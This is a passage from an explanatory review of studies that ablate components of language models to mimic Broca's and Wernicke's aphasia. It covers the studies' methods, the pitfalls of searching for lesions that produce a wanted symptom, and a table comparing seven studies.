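In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (January 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues added several safeguards. They compared the same mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one, used two methods of damage, and included random lesions of the same size. To choose components, they trained copies of each model on the speech of patients with one type of aphasia and ranked components by how much they contributed to this learning. They then damaged up to the top 2% in each original model. Damaging a component that helps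 a model learn to imitate Broca's aphasia wouldn't necessarily cause similar symptoms, so the ablations had to test this.

The main measure was a text version of a standard aphasia test, scored from 0 to 100. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random ones did. But the score combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so it measures the severity of an impairment, not its type. In the ordinary model, the lesions for the two types led to similar scores. In the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster, which could simply mean they did more damage.

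The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, and doctors diagnose aphasia below 93.8, so even a small drop would count as aphasia. A separate classifier could usually tell the two types of aphasia apart in text written by models trained on patients' speech, but the researchers don't report using it on the damaged models. The evidence that the lesions produced different types is mainly the models' replies to "How are you today?" One Broca lesion reduced the answer to "Yes", and one Wernicke lesion produced "You are not an AI model." These replies suggest a difference, but a few sentences aren't enough to establish a pattern of symptoms.

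Roll and colleagues examined that pattern directly in May 2026. They damaged seven kinds of weight matrix in every layer of five models with about a billion parameters each, and collected 112,426 responses. Another language model marked which symptoms of aphasia appeared in each response and in 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia. Because the researchers chose the lesions systematically, they did not depend on finding one that resembled a particular type.

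| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some lesions resembled one type of aphasia more than another, as earlier studies had reported, but the symptoms combined differently than in the human texts. In a smaller set of texts that speech specialists had marked, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 model texts. Part of the difference in loops may arise because the models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. Roll and colleagues found that symptoms involving repetition depended on this setting.

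They also found that damaging attention produced a different mixture of symptoms from damaging MLP blocks. The difference was modest, but it remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone did not explain it. In the larger model, which had 7 billion parameters, damaging any single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several together did. A researcher who damaged only one layer at a time could have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered.

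### Searching for a lesion that produces a wanted symptom

In a *lesion search*, the researcher chooses a symptom first and tries lesions until one produces it. Finding the symptom is therefore not good evidence about the ablated components, because the researcher would have kept searching until it appeared. Suppose each lesion has a 1% chance of making an answer look like Broca's aphasia for reasons unrelated to grammar. If these chances are independent, a researcher who tries 500 lesions has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that does so.

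*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes such a search in 11 models. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise types of aphasia in transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They ablated each attention head separately and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier then assigned the model's answer to the target type. They then added heads to the ablation in that order until the classifier gave the type a probability above 50%, and finally restored any heads whose ablation wasn't needed.

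The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type). To exclude meaningless output, the researchers gave their classifier a separate class for the loops and stray symbols that damaged models produce. Human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels for the damaged models' answers. For most models, the researchers also checked that a damaged model still answered that it knew the story of Cinderella.

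They then tested the lesions on new prompts. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. These lesions still harmed language in general. Across all the successful lesions, the damaged models typically answered 4 of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 when intact. For a Broca lesion and a Wernicke lesion in the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other. Across all pairs, the lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance.

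*Language Impairment as a Lens* concludes that lesions can isolate language functions in particular, though overlapping, circuits. The results from the new prompts support a weaker conclusion, because if a lesion had removed something specific to grammar, the model should have made similar errors when describing a holiday or a first job.

Restoring a single head removed the intended type for a median of 83% of the heads in a lesion, but 80% of the resulting answers were machine-like nonsense and only 13% resembled healthy speech. Removing a random direction from the activations also eliminated the intended type in 50 or 51 of the 54 cases. The aphasia-like answers therefore seem to have depended on a fragile combination of disturbances that the search had fitted to one answer.

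In the same study, the researchers also tried *steering*, which adds a direction to an intact model's activations. The direction was the average difference between the model's activations on patients' transcripts and on healthy people's transcripts. Steering produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions in the same models. They searched for the best layer and strength, but computed the direction from many transcripts, which may explain why steering worked better than the lesions on new prompts. However, the Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar, so most of what they added was common to both types.

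Yang and colleagues searched their 4,000 kinds of damage for matches to individual patients. For 97.8% of patients, they found one that matched the patient in at least six of the seven categories of response. They based the permitted differences on how much people's scores vary when they repeat the test. Comparisons with simulated baselines indicated that the matches depended on how the categories combined.

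These safeguards make accidental matches less likely, but they don't identify the units responsible for an error. When the researchers restricted the damage to the units most involved in naming, they matched about as many patients as before. A stronger test would be to choose the lesion using half the pictures and check whether it predicts the patient's errors on the other half.

Fridriksson and colleagues analysed all lesions except those after which the model collapsed or made almost no errors, and did not select lesions for their resemblance to a patient. They trained a statistical model on data from stroke patients to predict the location of brain damage from a patient's errors, then gave it the errors of a damaged language model. They compared the predicted damage with that of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the language model's. In the naming test, the prediction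 matched these patients' damage better than that of randomly chosen patients in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

However, the prediction and the comparison both use data from the same patients, and only the error counts come from the language model. Made-up error counts might pass the test just as often, so the result gives little information about how the language model works.

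To guard against these errors, researchers who search for lesions can choose the lesion with one set of prompts and report its effects on another, as *Language Impairment as a Lens* did. They can repeat the search with different prompts and see whether it finds the same components. They can also search for an invented type of aphasia, such as one that affects only words for colours. If the search succeeds about as often as it does for Broca's aphasia, then its success with Broca's aphasia is weak evidence of how the model organises language.

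The table below applies the steps to all seven studies. "Avoided" means the design makes the error unlikely. "Tested" means the researchers checked for it at least partly, whatever they found. "Open" means it could still affect the conclusions. A dash means the study draws no conclusion of that kind.

| Study | Unmatched items | Effect of the ablation method | General damage | Redundancy or self-repair | Too much inferred from a double dissociation | Misleading name for the component | Lesion search |
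|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Avoided | Open | Tested | Open | Avoided |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Tested | Open | Open | Open |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Open | Tested | Tested | Open | Open | Open | Avoided |
| Roll and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | — | Avoided | Avoided |
| Yang and colleagues | Avoided | Open | Tested | Open | — | — | Tested |
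| Fridriksson and colleagues | Avoided | Open | Tested | Open | — | — | Avoided |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens* | Open | Open | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
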